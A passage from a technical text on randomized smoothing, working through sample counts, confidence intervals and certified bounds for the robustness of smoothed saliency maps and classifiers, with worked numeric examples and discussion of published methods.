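The actual error depends on $\sigma$ through the spread of the scores. In the five-pixel network of the earlier sections, pixel 1 scores 1.0 on one side of the seam and 0.2 on the other, and the image lies very close to the seam. With $\sigma = 0.002$, almost every copy stays on the original side, and the standard deviation of the score is about 0.01. It rises to 0.21 at $\sigma = 0.005$ and to 0.40 at $\sigma = 0.1$, where the copies divide almost evenly. For the same typical error, $\sigma = 0.1$ therefore needs more than a thousand times as many copies as $\sigma = 0.002$. Deep networks have many seams, so they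 probably show the same tendency. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which SmoothGrad converged faster with smaller noise.

The noise level matters in another way when the certificate is a radius. Suppose that each noisy copy casts a yes-or-no vote, for a label or for a pixel's place among the highest-scored. By the bound from the previous section, the majority holds for changes of length up to

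$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p),$$

where $\underline p$ is a lower confidence limit for the exact share. Any error in $\underline p$ therefore gets multiplied by $\sigma$, and also by the steepness of $\Phi^{-1}$, which is much greater near 1. Losing 0.01 from a share of 0.80 shortens the radius by $0.035\sigma$, while losing 0.01 from a share of 0.99 shortens it by $0.27\sigma$.

Even a unanimous vote has a limit. If the exact share is $p$, all $q$ copies vote yes with probability $p^q$. Shares for which this probability is below $\alpha$ can be ruled out, so unanimity proves only that the share is at least $\alpha^{1/q}$. For a single vote with $\alpha = 0.001$, the largest radius that anyone can certify is

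| Sample count $q$ | Proven share $\alpha^{1/q}$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | $3.81\sigma$ |

A function that returns yes everywhere is stable under changes of any size, yet 100,000 noisy copies certify it only up to $3.81\sigma$. Reaching $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 copies, and Cohen and colleagues give the order of magnitude as $10^5$. In their plots of how many images remain certified as the radius grows, every curve falls gradually and then drops to zero at this sampling limit. A larger $\sigma$ raises the limit, but the smoothed map then shows less about the model.

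### Tighter intervals from the same copies

Hoeffding's margin is the same whether a pixel's votes are split evenly or nearly unanimous. Two common alternatives make use of the difference.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, applies to yes-or-no votes and works with the binomial distribution directly. If $k$ of $q$ copies vote yes, its lower limit is the smallest $p$ for which a count of $k$ or more would still have a probability above $\alpha$:

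$$\underline p = \inf\big\{p : P(\text{Bin}(q,p) \ge k) > \alpha\big\}.$$

Cohen and colleagues use this type of interval for labels, and it remains the usual choice in recent work such as *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

Variance-based intervals also apply to fractional scores. The empirical Bernstein inequality measures the sample variance $V$ and gives the lower limit

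$$\hat h - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{q}} - \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(q-1)}.$$

The last term accounts for the risk that the sample variance is lower than the true variance. Here are the lower limits for a single pixel with $q = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Observed scores | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 yes votes, 10 no | 0.931 | 0.976 | 0.960 |
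| 500 yes votes, 500 no | 0.441 | 0.451 | 0.421 |
| Fractional, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.441 | does not apply | 0.470 |

With the same thousand copies, the certified radius for the nearly unanimous pixel is $1.49\sigma$ using Hoeffding, $1.75\sigma$ using empirical Bernstein and $1.98\sigma$ using Clopper–Pearson. For the evenly split pixel, Hoeffding loses little because the variance really is as large as it assumes. Empirical Bernstein gives the widest interval there because it adds a margin for estimating the variance, even though the variance is already the largest possible.

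The coin from the previous section, which lands heads with probability equal to the score, can turn fractional scores into votes. Clopper–Pearson then applies, but the coin adds variance. In the last row of the table, it would raise the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5, and the Clopper–Pearson limit would be near 0.451. That is slightly better than Hoeffding's 0.441 but worse than the 0.470 that empirical Bernstein gives when applied directly to the scores.

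According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024), the width of a good interval for $p$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)\ln(1/\alpha)/q}$ when both answers are common among the votes, and to $\ln(1/\alpha)/q$ when one of them is rare. So when $p is near 0 or 1, reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many copies instead of a hundred. This helps with saliency maps, because most pixels of a sparsified map seldom receive a 1. With the failure probability divided among all 150,528 pixels, empirical Bernstein gives a margin of 0.011 for a pixel selected in 1 percent of 8,192 copies. Hoeffding gives 0.031 and would need about 65,000 copies to reach 0.011.

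The Clopper–Pearson interval is still more conservative than necessary. With $q$ votes there are only $q+1$ possible counts, so the true failure rate can equal $\alpha$ for only a few values of $p$ and is lower for the rest. When $p$ is above $\alpha^{1/q}$, the interval never fails. Voráček corrects this by drawing a random number $w$ between 0 and 1 and using it to choose a point between neighboring intervals. This interval fails with probability exactly $\alpha$, and he proves that no other valid interval is better. With 100 unanimous votes and $w = 0.5$, the radius grows from $1.50\sigma$ to $1.55\sigma$. However, two people with the same votes can report different radii if they drew different values of $w$.

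### Raw gradients and linear fits

All of these limits need scores with a known range, which raw gradients lack. Agarwal and colleagues assume instead that the length of the gradient never exceeds some number $G$. They prove that the estimated SmoothGrad map lies within Euclidean distance $e$ of the exact one, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, once

$$q \ge C\left(\frac{G}{e}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\alpha}$$

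for some constant $C$. The bound has the same form as Hoeffding's, with the inverse square of the error and the logarithm of $d$, and $\sigma$ is absent for the same reason. It controls the whole map's error at once, which is a stronger statement than a margin for each pixel. A margin of 0.031 at each of 150,528 pixels still allows a total error of length 12. The stronger result is possible because $G$ limits the length of the whole gradient, so its entries cannot all be large together. However, $C$ has no stated value, and a usable $G$ is hard to obtain for a deep network, so the formula shows how the cost grows without giving a number of copies.

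Agarwal and colleagues also study C-LIME, a version of the explanation method LIME for continuous features. C-LIME looks only at the model's outputs. It draws Gaussian copies of the input, records the output for each, fits a linear function to these outputs by least squares, and reports the fitted weights as the explanation. With unlimited copies the weights equal the SmoothGrad map, by the version of Stein's lemma in the previous section. With finitely many, C-LIME is much more expensive. For outputs between $-1$ and 1, the proven requirement is

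$$q \ge \frac{C\,d\,\ln(d/\alpha)}{\min\big(e\sigma^2,\; e\sigma^3/\|x\|,\; \|x\|,\; 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}.$$

The factor $d$ appears because a linear fit has $d$ unknown weights and each copy supplies one equation. An ImageNet image therefore needs at least 150,528 copies just to determine the weights. SmoothGrad gets all $d$ entries of the gradient from each copy.

For small $\sigma$, the smallest term in the denominator is $e\sigma^3/\|x\|$, and the required number of samples grows like $1/\sigma^6$. C-LIME estimates slopes from differences between outputs. When the copies lie close together, it divides those differences by very small distances, which magnifies any sampling error in the outputs. This effect appears in the proof as the inverse of a matrix whose entries shrink with $\sigma^2$.

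For large $\sigma$, the term $1/\sigma^2$ is smallest, and the required number of samples grows like $\sigma^4$. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the higher variance of widely spread copies. They have to prove that averages of products of pixel values are close to their expected values, and those products fluctuate more as the copies spread out. The $\sigma^4$ growth probably overstates how many samples are needed. A least-squares fit gives the same line whatever units the noise is measured in, so dividing the noise by $\sigma$ before fitting removes the effect of $\sigma$ on the products. The error in the weights is then roughly $s\sqrt{d/q}/\sigma$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of what the line leaves unexplained. Since $s$ cannot exceed 1 for these outputs, very heavy noise does not make the absolute error grow without limit. However, the weights also shrink, so the error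 relative to the map may not improve.

The same expression explains why small noise can work well in practice. If the model is smooth near $x$, a line fits its outputs almost perfectly at short distances, so $s$ falls faster than $\sigma$. The theorem can't rely on this because it also has to cover models whose outputs jump. In experiments on synthetic data and on data from online shopping and finance, both methods needed far fewer copies than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME.

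### What the confidence covers

The image $x$, the network and the set of allowed changes are fixed, so only the $q$ noise draws at $x$ are random. The probability $1-\alpha$ refers to the event that every estimate at $x$ lies within its margin of the exact average. If that event occurs, the Gaussian inequality bounds the exact average at $x+\delta$ for every $\delta$ of length up to $\rho$. This step involves no randomness, so it adds no failure probability, and the certificate holds even if an attacker sees it before choosing $\delta$.

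Hoeffding's inequality requires the noise to be drawn independently of $x$. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break that independence by choosing an image for which the draws are misleading. Drawing fresh noise for each image prevents this.

Levine and colleagues compare the estimated map at $x$ with the exact smoothed map at $x+\delta$. A user who receives two images and computes both maps has two estimates, and must add the error of the second. Suppose a pixel's estimated score is 0.80 with $q = 8{,}192$ and $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$. Its exact score at $x$ is at least $0.80 - 0.031 = 0.769$. After the change, the exact score is at least

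$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.769) - 0.2\big) \approx 0.704,$$

and a second estimate from another 8,192 copies is at least 0.673. Both sets of draws must succeed, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ for each, the combined statement holds with probability at least 0.90. It also holds only for the one changed image on which the user ran the second estimate. With 50 copies for each map, the same calculation gives a limit below zero.

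Cohen and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit the second estimate when the output is a label. A change just inside the certified radius cannot overturn the exact majority, but it can make the vote so close that someone who samples again cannot tell which label is ahead.

The failure probability also applies to each image separately. Certifying 1,000 images with $\alpha = 0.05$ can produce up to 50 faulty certificates on average, and nothing indicates which ones are faulty.

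### Certificates with fewer samples

To reduce this computation, several groups have looked for ways to certify with fewer copies. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a surrogate estimator for the radius, divides earlier methods into those that stop sampling early, those that use fewer samples on easy inputs, and those that reuse work across related models.

A single interval can already fail with probability $\alpha$, so drawing 1,000 copies, checking whether the certificate succeeds, and drawing more if it fails can push the total failure probability above $\alpha$. To allow early stopping, Voráček uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every draw and keep the probability that any of them fails to at most $\alpha$. One version updates its interval only when the sample count reaches a power of two, and allows the $k$th update a failure probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, which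 adds up to $\alpha$ however long the sampling continues. Another sets up a betting game for each possible value of $p$ that would be fair if that value were correct. It rules out a value once the bettor's money in that game has grown by a factor of $1/\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ if the game is fair.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the betting version decided whether a label was certifiable at radius 0.5 after 531 copies on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method and the customary fixed 100,000. At radius 2 it needed 2,130. It needs fewer copies because it only decides whether the label is safe at one preset radius. When Voráček instead asked for an interval of a given width, the betting version needed about 47,000 copies for a width of 0.02 and 200,000 for 0.01, so halving the width again required roughly four times as many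 copies. The reduction would probably be smaller for a saliency map than for a label, since all the pixels share the same copies and sampling has to continue until the slowest pixel that matters is settled.

The samples used to certify a network can be reused to certify a slightly modified version of it. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) stores the random seeds and the old network's predictions, runs the new network on the same noisy copies, and bounds how often the two disagree. Disagreements are rare, so the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow. If the networks agree on all of 1,000 copies, then with 99.9 percent confidence ($\alpha = 0.001$) they disagree on at most 0.7 percent of the noise. But the method needs the stored records, and it helps little when the networks differ substantially.

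*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines a more efficient way of dividing the failure probability among classes with a radius based on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change. This radius can be larger than the standard one because it uses information about the function that the standard certificate does not use.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once on the clean image instead of on noisy copies. They replace all but its last layer with a linear approximation and calculate how Gaussian noise would spread through it to the class scores. From this they derive a simple distribution over class probabilities, which takes little computation to sample, and apply a Clopper–Pearson interval to the samples. The method reduces the computation per image by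 nearly a factor of ten on standard hardware, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi.

Lin and colleagues present the result as a formal guarantee, but the interval covers only the error of sampling from the simplified distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behavior under noise. The linear approximation assumes short noise vectors, but for an ImageNet image with $\sigma = 0.25$ a typical noise vector has length 97. The shortcut would also be useless for gradient maps, because a linear function has the same gradient at every noisy copy, so smoothing would leave the map unchanged.

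In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) run the many-sample certificate on a few hundred unlabeled images and use the results to calibrate a test that approves a new image if the network is confident enough on a single noisy copy. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this reduces certification from 1,950 runs of the network per new image to one, or from 2,000 to 51 counting the runs that choose the label. The share of images certified also falls, from 70 to 56 percent at that radius and from 55 to 29 percent at radius 0.5.

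The faster test also has a weaker guarantee. An ordinary certificate has a small probability of error on each image separately. The faster test guarantees only that, averaged over future images like those in the calibration set, at most 5 percent will be approved even though the change has altered their label. The rate can be higher for a rare class of images. Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a compromise that runs the slower certificate whenever the faster test rejects an image. It certifies 72 percent of the images and needs an average of 829 runs per image, but its guarantee still holds only on average.

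## Certifying a similarity score against a fixed reference

The simplest certificate for an explanation covers a single number. Choose a reference map $r$, such as the base map of the unaltered image or a region that a doctor has outlined, and give every image $z$ the score

$$h(z) = s\big(m(z),\, r\big),$$

where $m(z)$ is the base map of $z$ and $s$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. The Gaussian inequality then applies directly to the average of $h$. The map may have 150,528 entries, but there is only one average to estimate, so the union bound over pixels is unnecessary. At $\alpha = 0.001$, estimating every pixel's score to the same margin would take 2.8 times as many noisy copies.

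### The procedure

1. Fix the reference $r$, the similarity score $s$, the noise level $\sigma$, the perturbation bound $\rho$, the sample count $q$ and the failure probability $\alpha$.
2. Draw $q$ fresh noise vectors and compute the base map of each noisy copy of $x$.
3. Score each of these maps against $r$, and average the scores to get $\hat s$.
4. Compute the one-sided Hoeffding error $c = \sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2q)}$.
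5. If $\hat s - c$ is positive, report the floor

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat s - c) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

Otherwise report 0.

The error is one-sided because only an overestimate of the average could make the lower bound too high. Suppose $\hat s = 0.85$, $\rho/\sigma = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Sample count $q$ | Error $c$ | Average at $x$ is at least | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|---|
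| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.791 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.831 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.850 | 0.74 |

Using more than 10,000 copies gains little. The remaining drop from 0.85 to 0.74 allows for the change to the image, and more sampling does not reduce it.

The procedure works for top-K overlap divided by $K$ and for cosine similarity between maps without negative entries. For signed maps, the cosine ranges from $-1$ to 1 and must be rescaled to $(1+\cos)/2$, which weakens the guarantee. An average cosine of 0.70 becomes 0.85 on the new scale, and the guaranteed lower bound of 0.74 converts back to a cosine of only 0.48.

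The upper half of the Gaussian inequality helps against targeted attacks, such as the one that moved a truck's saliency map to a cloud. If the cloud is the reference and the noisy maps of the original photograph overlap it by 0.05 on average over 10,000 copies, then with $\rho/\sigma = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, no allowed change can raise that average above 0.14.

### Average similarity and the similarity of averages

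With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the draws, the procedure proves that

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[s\big(m(x+\delta+\epsilon),\, r\big)\Big] \ge \text{floor} \qquad \text{for every } \|\delta\|_2 \le \rho.$$

The left-hand side is the average similarity score of the noisy maps near the altered image. This can differ considerably from the score of a smoothed map, which is computed after averaging the maps. The statement also doesn't compare the smoothed maps of two images with each other.

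In the five-pixel network with $\sigma = 0.1$, let the reference be map $a$. About 53 percent of the noisy copies have map $a$ and a cosine of 1, and the rest have map $b$ and a cosine of 0.65, so the average cosine is 0.84. The smoothed map, a blend of $a$ and $b$, has a cosine of 0.92 with $a$. For any reference $r$, the smoothed map's cosine with $r$ is never below the average cosine, provided that every noisy map has length 1 before averaging and the average cosine is positive. This is because the smoothed map's cosine equals the average cosine divided by the smoothed map's length, and that length is at most 1. The certified floor on the average cosine therefore also holds for the smoothed map.

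For top-K overlap, the averaged map can score lower against the reference than the individual maps do on average. Suppose $K = 1$ and the reference selects pixel 1. On 60 percent of the noisy copies, pixel 1 scores 1.0 and pixel 2 scores 0.9. On the other 40 percent, pixel 1 scores 0 and pixel 2 scores 1.0. The average overlap with the reference is 0.6, but in the averaged map pixel 1 scores 0.60 and pixel 2 scores 0.94, so the overlap is 0.

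Comparing the outputs for two images with each other gives a looser bound than comparing each with a fixed reference. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) covers networks whose outputs are images, sets or other structured objects. Its method returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Let $R$ be the radius of a ball around the center for the original image $x$ that contains more than half of the altered image's noisy outputs, for any allowed change. The smallest ball for the altered image has a radius of at most $R$ and contains at least half of the same outputs, so the two balls share at least one output. By the triangle inequality, their centers are at most $2R$ apart.

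Finding the exact center can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein use the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. The guarantee then becomes $3R$, apart from a small allowance for sampling. If the first center were a fixed reference, the same ball would be enough to show that most noisy outputs stay within $R$ of it.

A single number also cannot show which pixels changed. An average overlap of at least 0.71 is possible whether the noisy copies all lose the same important pixels or each lose different, unimportant ones. Anani and colleagues call such image-level bounds "non-interpretable" and certify each pixel separately.

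### Why the reference comes first

Hoeffding's inequality requires one fixed function evaluated on independent draws. If the reference depends on the noisy maps that will be scored, the scoring function depends on the draws, and the certificate can be badly wrong.

Suppose the score is 1 when the brightest pixel of a map lies inside an outlined region and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that under noise the brightest pixel is equally likely to be any of 150,528 pixels. An annotator who has seen the 1,000 noisy maps could outline only the brightest pixel of each. Every copy would then score 1, and with $\rho/\sigma = 0.4$ the procedure would report a floor of 0.88. On a fresh noisy copy, the brightest pixel would fall inside the region less than 1 percent of the time.

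The base map at $x$ is a safe reference because computing it involves no noise. An estimated map is safe if it comes from a separate batch of copies. Kumar and Goldstein follow this rule by drawing new copies after choosing the center. Trying several references prepared in advance and reporting the best floor is also valid, as long as $\alpha$ is divided by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and 10,000 copies, this correction raises the error from 0.019 to 0.024. Trying several noise levels or similarity scores requires the same correction.

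The reference must also stay the same when the image changes. Software that recomputes the reference from each incoming image uses a different $h$ for the altered image, which the inequality does not cover. If the reference is the base map of an image that was already altered, the certificate guarantees similarity to a map that an attacker may have chosen. A human annotation or a map stored earlier avoids this problem.

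### Using the whole distribution of scores

The lower bound of 0.74 allows for the worst case, a function that scores 1 on a half-space containing 85 percent of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. If the observed scores all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, the true function is very different from this worst case, but the bound doesn't use that information.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, met the same waste when certifying a classifier's average confidence. They give the example of a classifier whose confidence is 0.55 on every noisy copy. Its average can never change, yet the mean-only bound certifies confidence above one half only for very small changes. Their remedy applies the Gaussian inequality once for each threshold $t$. Whether a copy scores at least $t$ is a yes-or-no question, so the share of copies that do can fall only as far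 as the inequality allows. Adding up these shares over all thresholds recovers the average:

$$\bar h(x+\delta) = \int_0^1 P\big(h(x+\delta+\epsilon)\ge t\big)\,dt \;\ge\; \int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(P(h(x+\epsilon)\ge t)\big) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right)dt.$$

In practice, Kumar and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over a finite list of thresholds. They estimate all the shares from the same copies and bound the errors with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which puts every share within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2q)}$ of its estimate at once, however many thresholds they use.

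The gain depends on how the scores are spread. All cases below have an average score of 0.85, with $\rho/\sigma = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Bound and observed scores | $q = 1{,}000$ | $q = 10{,}000$ | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only, any scores | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Distribution, 85% score 1 and 15% score 0 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Distribution, half score 0.8 and half score 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

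When the scores are all 0 or 1, the average already determines the distribution, so the distribution bound is no better than the mean-only bound. When the scores cluster, the distribution bound with a thousand copies is almost as good as the mean-only bound with unlimited copies. Sampling still weakens the bound in the last row, because 10,000 copies cannot rule out that about 2 percent of the noise leads to a score of 0.

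The five-pixel network is a favorable case because a noisy map's cosine with $a$ is always either 0.65 or 1. For $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$ and unlimited samples, the mean-only floor is 0.78 and the distribution floor is 0.81. The change that crosses the seam at a right angle lowers the average to exactly the distribution floor, so no higher floor is possible in this case.

In tests with 100,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues certified clearly more images with the distribution bound than with the mean-only bound. On CIFAR-10, this mostly held even when they calculated the mean-only bound as if there were no sampling error. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses both bounds to produce sets of labels that contain the right one with a chosen probability, and likewise finds that the mean-only bound discards a lot of information.

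### Percentiles for scores without a fixed range

Some measures, such as the Euclidean distance between two raw gradient maps, have no upper limit, so bounds based on a fixed range do not apply to their average. If 99 percent of noisy maps lie at distance 1 from the reference and 1 percent at distance 10,000, the average distance is about 101, while the median is 1.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, certify percentiles instead of averages. They needed this for object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around the objects in a picture. Their result is that after any change of length up to $\rho$, the $p$-th percentile of the scores lies between two percentiles of the original scores:

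$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

For the median and $\rho/\sigma = 0.4$, these are $\Phi(-0.4) \approx 0.34$ and $\Phi(0.4) \approx 0.66$. To see why, let $t$ be the 34th percentile of the original similarity scores. About 34 percent of noisy copies score below $t$. By the Gaussian inequality, altering the image can raise this share to at most 50 percent, so the new median is at least $t$. For a distance, where low values are good, the useful bound is that the new median is at most the original 66th percentile. In the example with the extreme distances, both percentiles are 1, so the median cannot move.

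With finitely many copies, one sorts the scores and uses the binomial distribution to find a position safely below the required percentile. For $\alpha = 0.001$, this is roughly the 300th lowest of 1,000 scores or the 3,300th lowest of 10,000. The calculation does not use the scores' values, so extreme scores do not distort it.

However, the median can hide poor scores on almost half of the noisy maps. If 85 percent of them match the reference perfectly and 15 percent not at all, the median stays at 1 after a change with $\rho/\sigma = 0.4$, while the share of complete mismatches may rise to 26 percent. For a score between 0 and 1, the distribution bound reflects that rise, so it is usually the better choice if failures on a minority of noisy copies matter.

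Percentile bounds can also be loose. Chiang and colleagues allowed changes of length 0.36 with $\sigma = 0.25$, so the bound guaranteed only that the new median would lie between the original 7th and 93rd percentiles. Their smoothed detector had an average precision of 32 percent on ordinary images, but its certified average precision was about 4 percent. The attack they tried reduced the share of objects found by 1.1 percent, which suggests that much of the gap came from the looseness of the bound, though a stronger attack might have done more damage.

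### The Credibility Index and average-case stability

Many stability measures also score noisy explanations against a fixed reference and average the results, but they don't certify the average. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) introduces one such measure, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), for business models that predict customer churn, credit risk and employee departures. The explanations are mostly SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features using a rule from game theory.

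The reference is the explanation $\phi(x)$ of the original record. Văduva and colleagues make $K = 20$ noisy copies $x'_k$, adding Gaussian noise to each numerical feature with a standard deviation of 3 percent of that feature's value and leaving categories such as contract type alone. They then compute

$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right).$$

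The weight $w_j$ is inversely proportional to feature $j$'s rank in the original explanation. With 20 features, the top five carry 63.5 percent of the weight. The reasoning is that a manager cares if the main reason for a prediction changes but hardly notices if the 14th and 15th reasons trade places.

Across three datasets, random forests had the most stable explanations, with an average score of 0.93, while XGBoost, another tree-based method, had the least stable, with an average of 0.85. The mean for one model of employee departures was 0.70, but some individual predictions scored 0.

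Văduva and colleagues acknowledge that these figures describe random noise, and they leave adversarial changes to future work. In the five-pixel image, for example, 3 percent noise flips the map from $a$ to $b$ on about 32 percent of copies, and the index averages about 0.80 over many copies. But brightening pixel 4 by 0.02, a smaller change than the noise typically makes, flips the map every time, and the same formula gives 0.37 for that one altered image.

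The index does come with a lower bound. Suppose that near $x$ the explanation changes by at most $L$ times the length of the change in the input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted difference for each copy is then at most $\|w\|_2\,L\,\|x - x'_k\|_2$, and averaging over the copies gives

$$\text{CIES}(x) \ge 1 - \frac{L\,\|w\|_2\,\bar\delta}{\sum_j w_j|\phi_j(x)|},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average length of the noise. Since $\bar\delta$ grows in proportion to the noise level, the bound falls in a straight line. It limits the index at $x$ under random noise and makes no claim about $x+\delta$.

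The bound also needs a finite $L$ that holds wherever the noisy copies land. All the models that Văduva and colleagues tested are built from decision trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that the SHAP values that the standard algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes for a decision tree are constant within each cell of a grid. Inside a cell, $L$ is therefore 0 and the bound is trivial, but no finite $L$ works for a neighborhood that includes a jump between cells.

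Văduva and colleagues report that the bound held in all 720 cases they checked, but this is not evidence about other inputs. They define the local constant $L$ as the largest ratio of explanation change to input change among the noisy copies, so the inequality follows by algebra for those same copies.

Turning the index into a certificate would take three changes. The noise scale would have to stay fixed when the record changes, because the Gaussian inequality compares two distributions with the same covariance. The bound $\rho$ would have to measure each feature's change in units of that feature's noise, and it would cover only the numerical features. Finally, the index would need far more than 20 copies. With 20 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the Hoeffding error is 0.42, so the certified lower bound for an index of 0.85 with $\rho/\sigma = 0.4$ would be only 0.29.

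## Certifying how many top pixels two maps share

Averaging can change which pixels rank highest, so a high average overlap with a fixed reference does not guarantee that two smoothed maps have similar top pixels. In 2019, Levine and colleagues certified the overlap of two maps' top pixels directly. Their proof compares smoothed scores two pixels at a time and counts how many of the top $K$ pixels must remain in the top $K$.

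### When one pixel stays above another

Suppose that pixels $i$ and $j$ have exact smoothed scores $\bar h_i$ and $\bar h_j$ at the image $x$. Pixel $i$ stays at least as high as pixel $j$ under every change of length up to $\rho$ if

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_j.$$

The factor 2 appears because both scores can move. By the Gaussian inequality, a change can lower pixel $i$ by up to $\rho/\sigma$ on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale and raise pixel $j$ by the same amount, so the gap between them can shrink by up to $2\rho/\sigma$. With $\rho/\sigma = 0.1$, a pixel that scores 0.80 stays above any pixel that scores at most 0.74.

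A single change to the input can lower one pixel's smoothed score and raise another's. In the five-pixel network with $\sigma = 0.1$, pixels 1 and 4 have their high scores on opposite sides of the seam. Darkening pixel 1 by 0.014 and brightening pixel 4 by the same amount lowers pixel 1's smoothed score from 0.62 to 0.56 and raises pixel 4's from 0.58 to 0.64. No smaller factor would be safe without more information about the map.

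In practice both scores are estimates. The exact score of pixel $i$ may be lower than its estimate by $c$, and that of pixel $j$ may be higher by $c$. For a pixel with estimated score $z$, the highest estimated score that a rival may have is therefore

$$\Lambda(z) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z - c) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) - c.$$

With 8,192 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, $c$ is 0.031, and the limit for a pixel at 0.80 falls from 0.74 to 0.67. Sampling error lowers the limit here about as much as the change to the image does. Because $c$ covers every pixel at once, the comparison is valid for all pairs without further correction.

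### From pairs to a count

Sort the estimated scores so that $\hat h_{[1]}$ is the highest. Levine and colleagues prove that at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ if

$$\Lambda\big(\hat h_{[i]}\big) \ge \hat h_{[2K-i]}.$$

$\Lambda(z)$ increases with $z$, so if the $i$-th pixel provably stays above the pixel at rank $2K-i$, then each of the top $i$ pixels provably stays above every pixel from rank $2K-i$ down. If the top $K$ after the image changes includes a pixel whose old rank number was greater than $2K-i$, it must also include all of the old top $i$, which stay above that pixel. Otherwise, the only possible newcomers are the $K-i$ pixels with old ranks from $K+1$ to $2K-i$, so at least $i$ of the old top $K$ remain.

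Suppose ten pixels have estimated scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.72, 0.70, 0.62, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10, with $K = 4$, $\rho/\sigma = 0.1$ and $c = 0.031$.

| $i$ | Score at rank $i$ | Limit $\Lambda$ | Score at rank $2K-i$ | Score at rank $2K-i+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

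The condition holds for $i = 2$ but fails for $i = 3$, because 0.67 is less than 0.70. The condition therefore certifies that two of the four top pixels remain.

The last column gives a better answer by comparing with rank $2K-i+1$, which is enough because the proof only needs the top $i$ pixels to stay above those below rank $2K-i$. Since 0.67 exceeds 0.62, three of the four pixels are certified to remain. The published condition is one rank too strict. It can never certify that all $K$ pixels remain, because for $i = K$ it would require a pixel's value to exceed itself by a margin. On a large image, where $K$ is in the tens of thousands, one rank makes almost no difference.

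The certificate also holds when $x$ is a tampered image. If the original lies within $\rho$ of $x$, the map the user sees shares at least $i$ top pixels with the original's smoothed map. The theorem bounds the number of shared pixels but does not identify them, so a user who cares about one particular pixel needs a separate guarantee.

### Why rescaled gradients fail

Levine and colleagues first applied the theorem to *scaled SmoothGrad*, their name for the average of the rescaled gradient maps. Its certificates on ImageNet were close to zero, even with 8,192 copies.

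With the margin $c = 0.031$, two scores must differ by at least 0.062 before their order can be certified, even if the image is unchanged. A few pixels have very large gradients, so dividing by the largest entry can leave most scores below 0.062. Suppose pixel A scores 0.06 and pixel B scores 0.02 on every noisy copy. A's score is always three times B's, but the gap of 0.04 is too small to certify. With unlimited copies, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, A would be certified to outrank any pixel scoring up to 0.032, including B, so the obstacle here is sampling error rather than the change to the image.

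Squaring the gradients makes the problem worse, since the two scores become 0.0036 and 0.0004. For Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, the largest certificate guaranteed 0.023 percent of the top pixels, or about 7 out of 30,106.

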